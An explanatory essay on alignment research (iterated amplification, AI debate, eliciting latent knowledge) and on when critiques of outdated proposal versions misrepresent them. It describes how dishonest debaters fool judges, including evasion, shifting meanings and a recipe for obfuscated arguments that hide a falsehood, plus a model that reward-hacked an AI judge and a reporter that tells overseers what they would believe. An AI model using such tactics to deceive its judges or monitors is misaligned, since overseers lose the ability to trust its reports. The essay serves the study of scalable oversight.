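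Yudkowsky listed what he would have to believe before he took a practical interest in the approach. Developers would have to be able to build the imitators before someone else's unaligned AI ended the world, and to train them without having to trust an unaligned AI. The imitations, and imitations of whole groups of imitations, would have to keep people's good intentions despite their flaws. Together they would have to be capable enough to make a decisive difference, with those good intentions still governing the result. The whole process could be perhaps twenty times slower than an unsafe rival, but not a million times slower.

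Christiano didn't claim to have a complete description. He replied that nobody was claiming to be done with alignment, and that the main question was which directions were most promising. He thought rival approaches faced most of the same difficulties. Yudkowsky agreed with part of this. He considered it normal for an alignment idea to solve one problem while creating others, said he couldn't point to a MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI, and recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

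But Yudkowsky also concluded that the approach could not produce an aligned, powerful AI unless someone already had an aligned superintelligence. That is a claim about every possible setting, and failing to find one that works doesn't prove it. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano invited people to show that his approach was doomed and asked for arguments that natural attempts to fix a problem systematically fail. In a later exchange, he estimated a more than one-in-three chance that alignment techniques, once they worked, would keep working as AI improved, without much extra effort each time. He thought Yudkowsky would put the chance below one in ten.

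A one-in-three chance of success can justify years of research, so "it isn't finished" is a fair reply to someone who wants the work to stop, but not to someone who asks whether a company could safely rely on the scheme. A defender who answers one objection with a choice from the table's middle column still has to deal with the difficulty listed beside that choice.

### Straw men, commitments and retractions

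Whether Yudkowsky misrepresented Christiano depends on what it means to hold a position. Douglas Walton's *The straw man fallacy* (1996) uses a three-part test from a textbook by Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. Under this test, a critic commits the fallacy by attributing a position to an opponent who holds a different one, and arguing against the attributed position as though it were the opponent's. Misquoting someone for another purpose is a different mistake.

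Walton defines a person's position as the statements they have committed themselves to by what they said in the discussion, not what they privately believe. An opponent who is present is best placed to say what they think now, though they remain committed to what they said earlier. If the opponent is absent, critics should keep strictly to the text and give them the benefit of the doubt where it allows several readings. Walton recommends a conditional verdict when the evidence can't settle the matter, which is especially likely if nobody recorded the conversation.

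The million predictors require that kind of judgment. Yudkowsky described an earlier version correctly if Christiano proposed them as part of his scheme, but gave them too much weight if Christiano meant them only as an illustration. Yudkowsky allowed for the second possibility in his text. Walton and Macagno, in *Diagnosing Misattribution of Commitments*, distinguish strong commitments from weak ones, and a method that a researcher suggests when pressed for an example is surely a weak one.

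People can also withdraw commitments. In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Krabbe (1999) sets out and extends an account that he and Walton published in 1995. Reasonable discussants must sometimes give way to a good argument, but a discussion can't progress if people withdraw whatever becomes inconvenient. Krabbe would therefore allow many withdrawals but give them consequences.

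In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter says that the fine skating weather will last because John told him the almanac says so. When Olga doubts the almanac, Peter drops that argument and cites the weather reports instead. If Olga then asks whether John can be trusted, she is attacking an argument Peter no longer uses, and Krabbe suggests that this may count as a straw man. Peter is still committed to his forecast, but he now has to support it with the weather reports. Christiano was in much the same position after he gave up the million predictors. The resources they required no longer counted against him, but he still believed that developers could make a reliable system, and he now had to support that belief with verification and transparency.

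Krabbe also makes Yudkowsky's complaint about shifting variables more exact. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of a valid argument has to give up at least one of its premises. If they need that premise elsewhere, giving it up damages their own case. A defender of IDA who limits each person to a day of thinking, to keep data collection manageable, can't later give those people years to learn calculus.

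Critics can mislead even when they describe their target accurately. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified a second form of the fallacy. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) explains that in this form the critic picks a relatively weak opponent and so gives a false impression of the opposition in general. An early version of a proposal can be that weak opponent. Someone who accurately describes and refutes the ALBA program today still misleads readers if they let them think this disposes of every form of IDA.

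Walton discusses another subtle form, which the logician Augustus De Morgan described in 1847. A critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another from other members, then holds the whole party to a conclusion that needs both. A critic of IDA would do this by arguing both that its overseers see only two words at a time and that a long, manipulative message could corrupt them. Each claim is true of one variant, but no overseer has both problems. Saunders warned of the opposite mistake, in which defenders combine the strengths of different variants.

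Defenders can also be unfair to critics by improving a proposal after the fact. Aikin and Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), call this an "iron man". In their example, the American politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that President Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer correctly said that Reagan had. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that taxes had fallen overall under Reagan, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. The new claim was easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it. Supporters of a proposal do the same if they read a later safeguard into the original paper and say its first critics attacked a straw man.

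### When an outdated target is a misrepresentation

If a position consists of what someone has said and not withdrawn, a private change of mind doesn't alter it. Critics who attack the published version are still describing the position on record. Once the researcher has announced the change where a careful critic would look, it becomes wrong to present the old version as the researcher's current view. A critique with an outdated target therefore misrepresents a proposal when all of the following are true:

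- At least one premise that the argument needs is false of the later version.
- The critic presents the conclusion as applying to the later version, to the whole agenda or to what the researcher now thinks.
- The change was already on record when the critic made the claim.

If a critique's premises are still true of the later version, the objection still applies, however old it is. If the critic names the old version and claims only that this version fails, the critique remains correct about that version. If the proposal changed after the critique was written, or nobody announced the change, the critic made no mistake at the time, but readers need to know the critique's date. Anyone who repeats the critique is making a new claim and should check again whether the proposal has changed.

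It isn't always clear where a careful critic would look. A critic can easily find a notice at the top of the original post, but may miss a remark far down a comment thread even after an honest search. The critic's purpose also matters. Aikin and Casey argue that attacking a weak or distorted version of a view is a fallacy only when the critic uses it to end a discussion too early and to make the opponent look incompetent. A teacher who refutes ALBA as an exercise does neither.

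By this standard, Yudkowsky didn't misrepresent Christiano, even though his argument about exact imitation needed a premise that Christiano rejected and his conclusion was about the whole approach. He warned that he might have misunderstood the approach, considered rougher imitation too, and published Christiano's corrections beside his own text. Someone who quotes only Yudkowsky's conclusion today to describe Christiano's proposal would be misrepresenting it.

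### A view that Christiano "may well have" stated

Later readers often learned about IDA from summaries, and the views in a summary can be hard to date. Chi Nguyen's *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* appeared in August 2020, but Nguyen had written it in the summer of 2019 and included nothing released after September of that year. Christiano reviewed the first third to a half in the summer of 2020, and Nguyen inserted his comments without changing the surrounding text. A single page can therefore contain Nguyen's 2019 view of the agenda and Christiano's own view from a year later.

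The summary discusses intent-aligned AI, which tries to do what its user wants, and corrigible AI, which leaves people in control even if taking control from them would serve their long-term goals. Nguyen reported that in April 2018 Christiano thought a corrigible AI must be intent aligned, but an intent-aligned AI need not be corrigible. Christiano commented on the first claim, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)."

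Nguyen supports the report with a quotation from Christiano about an AI that pursues a person's long-term values so effectively that it takes power away from them in the short term. That AI is aligned but not corrigible, so the quotation supports only the claim he didn't reject. It doesn't show that he ever held the other claim, and his own comment doesn't settle whether he did. If he did say it in 2018, a critic writing in 2019 would have been attacking his stated view, and if he didn't, the critic would have been relying in good faith on a mistaken report. After August 2020, anyone who cites the summary has neither excuse, because the correction appears directly below the claim.

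Such a critic would also miss the more important part of Christiano's view. He said that the disputed implication wasn't very important in either direction. The claims he cared about were that an intent-aligned AI will try to be corrigible if its user wants that, that it will probably succeed if corrigibility is easy, and that corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome. An AI that always lets people correct it but doesn't try to help them would be a counterexample to the claim he disowned. It would count against his remaining view only if it also led to a bad outcome.

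A reader asked which texts gave Christiano's current views on corrigibility, and Nguyen didn't know. Nguyen suggested that readers might assume Christiano endorsed whatever he had left without comment in the part he reviewed. But the introduction says that his review doesn't imply endorsement of any part, and a busy reviewer can easily leave a mistaken sentence uncorrected. A critic who relies on a passage Christiano left without comment should attribute it to Nguyen.

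### The prize entrant's second point

Eric Langlois made two points in a comment on *Prize for probable problems*. The first won part of the prize. In the second, he questioned what amplification adds. He argued that if the final system shares a person's values, it and every system before it must contain those values in some form, so each round of training must preserve them. But if developers have a training method that reliably preserves a person's values, they could probably use a similar one to teach those values to a powerful AI without the intermediate rounds.

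Another commenter replied that this might rest partly on a misunderstanding, and cited Saunders's account of the low-bandwidth variant. In that variant, the first system can't learn the person's values. It learns to be corrigible, and a later system can learn values only after many rounds, possibly from a different user.

Langlois accepted that there might be a misunderstanding, then made the same argument with "corrigibility" in place of "values". If every round preserves corrigibility, developers could teach it directly instead. The correction removed a false premise but didn't weaken the objection, which needed only some desirable property that passes from each system to the next.

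A more serious weakness came up in a further reply. Distillation trains a faster system to match a powerful one that is already aligned or corrigible. A method that works with such a strong teacher may not work when the only teacher is an unaided person, so amplification is used to supply a stronger one. The writer agreed that developers could skip amplification if they didn't need a stronger teacher. The objection therefore depends on whether training needs an overseer more capable than an unaided person, and that question applies to both high- and low-bandwidth overseers.

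Langlois did not set up a straw man. Langlois raised the point as a doubt about whether IDA helps, not as a fatal flaw, and the argument still applied after Langlois replaced the mistaken premise. The first reply was accurate but described only the low-bandwidth variant. A defender of the high-bandwidth variant would have needed a different answer even to the original wording.

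## Testing whether an old objection survives a revision: debate

Langlois could replace a mistaken premise and keep the objection because the conclusion didn't depend on the mistake. Readers can run the same check whenever a proposal changes after someone has criticised it:

1. Write the objection out as a list of premises and a conclusion.
2. Mark each premise that the revision makes false.
3. Ask whether the conclusion, or a weaker form of it, still follows from the premises that are left.
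4. Look for new weaknesses in whatever the researchers added.

The last step is easy to forget once a revision seems to have answered the objection. Debate suits this test because researchers have published several sets of rules for it since 2018 and have usually stated what each set assumes about the debaters.

### The 2018 protocol

In Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result, the judge's extra power comes from the debaters taking turns. If Bob can reply to Alice's evidence, the judge can settle whether Alice has a move that beats every reply, and each further turn adds another layer. Go has the same structure. Whether the first player can force a win depends on an enormous tree of possible games, but a novice can find out by watching one game between two perfect players and counting the score.

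Counting primes shows how much the debaters have to know. Suppose they debate how many primes there are below 2^200, a 61-digit number. They can keep halving the range, as they would a long calculation, and after 200 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. But Alice has to be able to count the primes in any range Bob picks, and the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^100 steps. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

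Irving and colleagues called such results analogies and didn't expect real systems to handle all of PSPACE. They also published their own list of reasons to worry, including that judges might stick with what they already believe. The halving method also fails for a process with random steps, because a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely.

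### The rules of 2019 and 2020

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe how a team at OpenAI tried debate on people in 2019. Two debaters who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one honestly and one dishonestly, before a judge who didn't know the subject. One question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Free-form debates didn't work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

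One reason was that dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from the weak part of their argument. The team introduced structured rounds, in which each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the only subject of the next round, and whoever wins the final, very narrow round wins the debate.

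The structured rounds made another problem more obvious. Debaters had only 250 characters for an argument, which left room for vague wording, and dishonest debaters used it to shift their meaning later. For example, a debater could write that the ice is "lighter" than the water, then claim to have meant total weight or density, whichever was more convenient. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. People can't be copied, so for the human trials the team proposed using a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point.

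*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) listed further repairs. If the rules pick at random which debater chooses the next topic, a dishonest debater can keep returning to the same question, so the debate may never reach a point that the judge can settle. The paper introduced recursion payments, in which a debater gives up a small part of their score to choose where the debate goes next. If neither debater is willing to do this, the debate ends. The paper also changed the scoring. Suppose the honest answer is that a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The overconfident figure will look better 98% of the time, so training debaters to win as often as possible would teach them to exaggerate. The new scoring rule penalises confident mistakes heavily enough to make the honest figure the best one to give.

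Each repair removes a condition that one of the objections depends on. Evasion works only if a debater can move on without answering a question, shifting meanings works only if nobody can hold the debater to one meaning, and looping works only if repetition is free. These objections don't apply to the structured rules, though the first two still apply to any experiment in which the debaters simply exchange speeches. The payments may also create a new weakness, since an honest debater has to pay too, and too high a price would discourage useful questions.

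In theory, cross-examination also extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. This still holds only for debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Obfuscated arguments

The same 2020 post described the problem of hidden mistakes that still worried Barnes in 2021. Barnes and Christiano called an argument obfuscated if so few of its steps were false that neither debater could find one, even though both knew the conclusion was wrong.

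They illustrated it with a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a primality test, which quickly shows that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that some step in the honest proof is wrong but that it's hard to say which. A judge who checks individual steps will find every one correct in the honest proof and almost every one correct in the dishonest argument.

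A liar can hide a flaw with little effort by using a recipe from formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts both A and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, because the implication fails only when A is true. The liar can split both assertions again the same way, which leaves one falsehood among four claims, and after ten rounds there is one among 1,024.

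Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw. A judge who checks ten different steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and would need to check 500 for an even chance. But if the argument were robust enough to fail only when at least 100 of its steps are false, ten checks would expose a wrong conclusion about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to search or robust enough to tolerate some mistakes, and that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

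They didn't expect the RSA example to defeat a real debate, since the honest debater could explain that a proof about primality tests is much easier to check than a search for factors. They were more concerned about their physics debates because, as far as they could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they had been studying. The honest arguments were complicated too. Two that they mapped had around 30 steps each with less than half of the structure filled in, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater.

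This undid most of the promise of the earlier theorems for debaters with realistic computing power. If debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, people can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, meaning those with a proof short enough to write out and check. In the comments under the post, Barnes explained that iterated amplification has the same difficulty when someone divides a task into questions the model can't answer.

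Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute, and Barnes and Christiano didn't present this general problem as new. Their new finding was that dishonest people could often create such situations deliberately, in ordinary language, and make them hard to tell from honest play. In 2018 a defender of debate could have replied that the problem might be confined to special cases. That reply was much weaker by the end of 2020 because there was better evidence for the objection.

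### Doubly-efficient debate

The objection about computing power assumes that the honest side may have to carry out an exponential number of steps. The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues made that assumption false. In these protocols, the models write out a chain of reasoning, and the debate narrows their dispute to a single step, which a person judges. For a calculation of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, only a little more than the calculation itself. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the calculation is. Under some conditions, the protocols also handle random steps, which Irving and colleagues had left as an open problem.

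The conclusion therefore no longer follows. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* compares the revision to requiring a programmer to document how and why every piece of the code works. Hidden flaws stop being a problem because the debaters can go through everything, but the method covers only arguments short enough to write out in full. This gives up much of debate's original appeal, which was that a judge could trust a huge argument after following one path through it.

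Newer papers don't always keep the weaker assumption. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge must read. Suppose a circuit of about a million logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the 20-bit address of one that is wrong. The judge reads the address, the gate's output and its two inputs, which is 23 bits. The general result covers everything that the 2018 protocol could settle, but it again assumes all-powerful debaters. The old objection about computing power therefore applies to this paper, even though it doesn't apply to the one from 2023.

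### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) presents rules meant to deal with hidden flaws without making the debaters write everything out. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and the debate moves on to that subclaim. She gains if she predicts the direction of his error and loses if she gets it wrong. A person judges the last subclaim directly.

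Suppose Alice offers 1,000 steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give every step a 999 in 1,000 chance of being true and still say that the argument fails, because he expects exactly one false step. To gain an advantage, Alice would have to name a step where she can tell whether his probability is too high or too low, which she can't do without knowing something about where the flaw is. The proof shows that Bob can find good enough probabilities using about as much computation as Alice. A liar therefore gains almost nothing on average, a property called soundness.

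An honest Alice also has to be able to win. This property, called completeness, requires the argument to be stable. A breakdown into subclaims is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 1,000, so an error of 0.1% on each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is only that a majority do, ρ is 4. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence, but they don't know how often real questions have that much.

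The 2020 objection was that liars can win debates. The honest debater has to point to a false step to win, but a dishonest debater can build an argument whose false step neither debater can find, and a judge can't tell such an argument from a long honest one. The new rules block this conclusion because the honest debater no longer has to point to the false step. But liars can still build these arguments and judges still can't recognise them, so any rule that stops the liars must also reject some honest arguments. The protocol does this deliberately, so a true claim loses if the only arguments for it are unstable.

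The revision also introduced weaknesses that the 2023 protocols didn't have. A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the debaters need to be similar models, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. The 2023 protocols, by contrast, protect the honest side even from an opponent with unlimited computing power. Bob's work may also grow quickly with the number of subclaims. The proof's bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims at a time, which is more than a billion when q is ten.

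### How far should the 2025 result change minds?

Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the announcement but didn't think it should substantially change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She called the full paper's title "a bit misleading" and expected it to be changed in a later version. Irving agreed with her comment and hoped for more experiments with people.

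Jacob Pfau asked Barnes to elaborate. Pfau suggested that she might have already known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, in which case most other people who had heard of the problem should still find the result significant. Or she might think that Bob's strategy would be too demanding in practice. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem. She said a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but accepting the honest ones is hard. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post. When Thomas Kwa asked which claims might lack a stable argument, she named any structure in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps to be correct.

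Barnes and Pfau can both be right, because how much a reader has learned depends on what they believed before. A reader who thought liars would always be able to exploit recursive debate has learned something important, while one who wanted to use debate to confirm long, delicate arguments has learned much less.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has been revised since this exchange. The version dated July 2026 has the same title and three more authors. According to a footnote, the new authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which came from the preprint's definition of stability. The old definition, which Barnes was commenting on, used the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the new one uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone. Under the new definition, a proof that needs every step to be correct does count as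 stable, but with a ρ equal to the number of steps, so the protocol saves no work on it and her objection still holds in practice. Because both versions have the same title, citing the title alone doesn't identify which theorem is being criticised.

### A successor in October 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same class of stable problems with simpler rules. Alice again breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then has two options. He can show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or he can pick a subclaim at random for the next round, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument.

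Suppose Alice's claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and she says that 66 do. If no majority does, at least 17 of those 66 don't support it, so checking one at random exposes her about a quarter of the time. If she says that exactly 50 support it, being wrong about one paper is enough to overturn the claim, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under the rules, that makes her argument too sensitive to a single error.

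If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of d levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch a liar at least 99% of the time. A judge who checked everything would have to check 99^3 claims, nearly a million.

Bob no longer has to know or estimate which subclaims are false, so the protocol works against an Alice of any strength, which answers Gurkenglas's question. The protocol also guarantees honesty on each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees it only on average over many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

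The limit Barnes described remains, and a theorem now shows why. If the best available breakdown of a claim has sensitivity ρ at every level, Bob and the judge together need on the order of ρ^d human judgments under any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers without inspecting how they reach them. For a chain that fails if any step fails, this is as much work as checking every step. No protocol of this kind can avoid that work, though an honest debater may still find a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

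| Objection | Version first hit | Change made | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The honest debater needs unlimited computing power | 2018 protocol | Polynomial-time protocols (2023) | Answered for arguments the debaters can write out; applies again to the 2026 results on reading time |
| A liar can choose the outcomes of random steps | 2018 protocol | Protocols for random steps (2023) | Answered under some conditions |
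| Debaters evade questions | Free-form human debates (2019) | Structured rounds | Answered in structured debate only |
| Debaters shift their meaning | Structured human debates (2019) | Cross-examination | Mostly answered for AI debaters; awkward to test on people |
| Debaters loop back to the same question | Structured rules with random choice of topic | Recursion payments (2020) | Answered |
| Obfuscated arguments let liars win | 2018 protocol in theory, human debates in practice | Prover-estimator debate (2025) and its 2026 successor | Answered in theory |
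| Honest but fragile arguments lose | Prover-estimator debate (2025) | None | Live; a 2026 theorem limits what new rules can do |
| Judges have systematic biases | 2018 protocol | None in the protocols above | Live |

The objection in the last row has survived every revision because all the proofs rely on the judge answering the final, simple questions correctly. Charlie Steiner raised it again in 2025, asking what happens if people always rate gloomy claims as improbable. Irving called systematic bias a big issue and gave the example of organisations that plan to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, where people would love to believe that a new scheme works.

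### Which version did the experiments test?

The physics debates tested structured rules with cross-examination, and their most important finding was that obfuscated arguments are easy to make. Most later experiments used simpler set-ups. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes studies in which two debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge hasn't. The debaters argue for different answers to a question about the story, and both can quote passages that the judge knows are genuine. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The studies compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong. These studies test whether debate helps a judge who lacks information. The judge could understand the story if allowed to read it, so success wouldn't show that debate works for arguments with thousands of interlocking steps.

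In the 2025 discussion, Irving complained more broadly that experiments on scalable oversight since the original paper had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted studies that use well-trained judges and test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, not only whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests debate as a training method, the use the 2018 paper proposed. The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems with known answers, using another language model as the judge that assigned rewards. When they trained a single model, the judge's scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to get high scores with wrong answers. Training two models to argue against each other reduced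 this effect. This is good evidence that an opponent makes a judge harder to fool, but the judge was an AI, and the result doesn't test the guarantees of the 2025 protocol.

Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*, using the first complete version built from language models and reinforcement learning. They used long reasoning tasks with checkable answers and carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but they still report misaligned incentives. This counts against using the protocol in practice, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which describes what happens once training reaches an equilibrium, not whether it will reach one.

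Another 2026 study, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that rebuttals added nothing on code, logic and mathematics problems. Judges did equally well when they saw only a proposed solution and a critic's opening speech. This is a reason to doubt the value of extra speeches, but it leaves open whether recursion would help, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and the debaters didn't narrow their dispute round by round as the recursive protocols require.

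### A critic sent back to 2018

In a 2025 online discussion, a critic of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* read its plan for amplified oversight as assuming that developers can give a debater the goal of getting to the truth, and asked for a more detailed sketch of why the plan would work. One of the paper's authors called this reading wildly inaccurate, because debate is a game designed to make honesty the winning strategy, whatever the debaters' goals. The author recommended the 2018 paper for the basic case and added that cross-examination had been a big advance since then.

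The author was right that the premise was false of the 2018 protocol and of every protocol since. The reading advice was less helpful. The 2018 paper explains why an adversarial game might favour honesty, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A reader who stopped there might object to that assumption, which the 2023 protocols had already removed. Cross-examination wouldn't have helped with obfuscated arguments either, and the prover-estimator protocol was not yet public when DeepMind's paper appeared.

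The critic's stronger objection was that debate assumes a judge who wants the truth, which the critic thought reasonable for a person but not for another AI. The author agreed that debate makes this assumption. DeepMind's paper suggests using the previous generation of AI, already aligned, to judge the next. The critic replied that no fully aligned model exists and that each generation would probably be less aligned than the one before. The author thought each generation could turn out either more or less aligned, since a more capable model is also better at finding the situations in which its successor would misbehave. Debate depends on a trustworthy judge whatever rules the debaters follow. Irving and colleagues had already proposed in 2018 that models should learn to predict human verdicts, because human time is expensive, so this objection applies to the original plan as well as to DeepMind's.

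## When the problem stays and the method changes: eliciting latent knowledge

Every version of debate has a judge, so readers can compare the old rules with the new ones directly. Work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is harder to follow because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has changed its method several times, though it still wants to solve the problem it posed in 2021.

A critic of ELK may attack the problem itself, doubting that a model's knowledge can be put into human terms or that doing so would make AI safe. A critic may instead attack one strategy for solving it, such as training a model on easy questions. Other critics object to ARC's practice of rejecting any strategy once someone can describe a plausible case in which it fails.

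When ARC changes its strategy, only objections to the old strategy can become outdated. If ARC stops proposing to train on easy questions, critics no longer need to point out that honest answers may not extend to hard ones. But if a powerful model's concepts have no human equivalents, every strategy faces that difficulty. Likewise, the complaint that ARC discards methods that would work on real systems applies as long as ARC keeps its rule. Some objections to the old strategy also still apply because the next strategy relies on the same premise.

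### Translating or imitating

In the vault example, a predictor works out what the cameras will show. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues add a "reporter", a second component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. To make failures easy to describe, they suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's has a single variable for where the diamond is.

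The reporter they want, the "direct translator", converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports whether the diamond is inside the vault. The reporter they fear, the "human simulator", uses only the actions and the predicted footage, and answers as a person who saw them would.

Correctly labelled training examples can't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistakes.

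One strategy is to add training examples labelled by someone who knows more than an observer could. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer who thinks of 12, 17 and 90 finds no sign of them and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, so training penalises it.

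The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks for all hundred flaws. It gets these examples right. But if the AI later exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows, this reporter will miss tampering that the direct translator would catch.

Christiano and colleagues then gave the operator AI assistants trained by methods such as debate or amplification. They assumed that these methods work as well as anyone could hope, but still found a counterexample. Such assistants improve human understanding through something like ordinary science, whereas the predictor learns by gradient descent, the standard training method of adjusting a model in small steps to reduce its errors. Gradient descent may find some things out with far less compute. Assistants able to teach people everything the predictor knows might then take much more compute to train than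 the predictor itself, and a reporter could pass by imitating a person informed by the best assistants the developers could train.

They also tried to penalise features that a human simulator would probably have.

| Penalty on reporters that | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Are complex | The translator only has to locate a few concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of a person | If the predictor is large enough, translating its concepts takes more description than a person does |
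| Compute for a long time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | If the training questions are easy enough, simulating a person has a fixed cost, while the cost of translation grows with the predictor |
| Read late stages of the prediction | The translator can stop once the predictor has worked out where the diamond is | Once a robber has rigged the camera, a bad reporter can stop even earlier, because people will clearly believe the diamond is safe |
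| Work with many different predictors | The translator depends on one predictor's details, while the simulator needs only its footage | A bad reporter can memorise the right predictor and talk nonsense when connected to any other |

### One conceivable failure is enough

These counterexamples don't show that a bad reporter is likely. Christiano and colleagues expected real models to reason in messier ways than a Bayes net, but they thought a model might sometimes reason like one, and they wanted a strategy that would still work if it did. One reason they gave for this strict standard was that a method that depends on people outsmarting the AI could break down soon after AI overtakes them, leaving little time to find another. The other was that researchers can test ideas much faster on simplified cases than on real systems.

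The standard is limited because defeating a strategy requires describing a model that gives a clearly wrong answer to a straightforward question despite knowing the right one. This matters for some objections to the problem itself. For example, one commenter on Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and their circumstances, so the model's calculations can't show whether it is serving human purposes. That is a serious difficulty for deriving the whole of alignment from a model's internals, but a much weaker objection to the narrower problem of 2021, because whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on what anyone intended.

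ARC still states its standard on its home page, and admits there that it may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. A critic who points this out in 2026 is therefore addressing ARC's current position, but needs to argue that the limitation is too serious to accept, since ARC already acknowledges it.

### Explanations in place of answers

In November 2022, ARC described mechanistic anomaly detection, a strategy that needs no reporter. Researchers collect situations in which the diamond appears safe and is safe, then look inside the model for the reason it predicts that appearance. That reason might be that the model represents light bouncing off a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new situation, they check whether it does so for the same reason. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of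 video, the picture doesn't change, but the original arrangement of atoms is gone, so the usual explanation fails.

The human simulator is no longer a counterexample, because the strategy doesn't train anything to answer questions. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't cover the strategy, because the strategy uses the model's internal workings as well as its behaviour. But the strategy needed a precise definition of "explanation", a test of whether an explanation covers a new case, and a way to find explanations. Christiano thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible, with this plan or any other.

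Over the next two years, ARC worked on what it calls heuristic explanations. Nobody expects to prove why a large network behaves as it does, so ARC looked for a weaker kind of argument, a best guess that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows why this could be useful. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each holds for one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The probability that all three hold is then 10^-18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples in total, whereas seeing all three conditions hold at once would take around 10^18.

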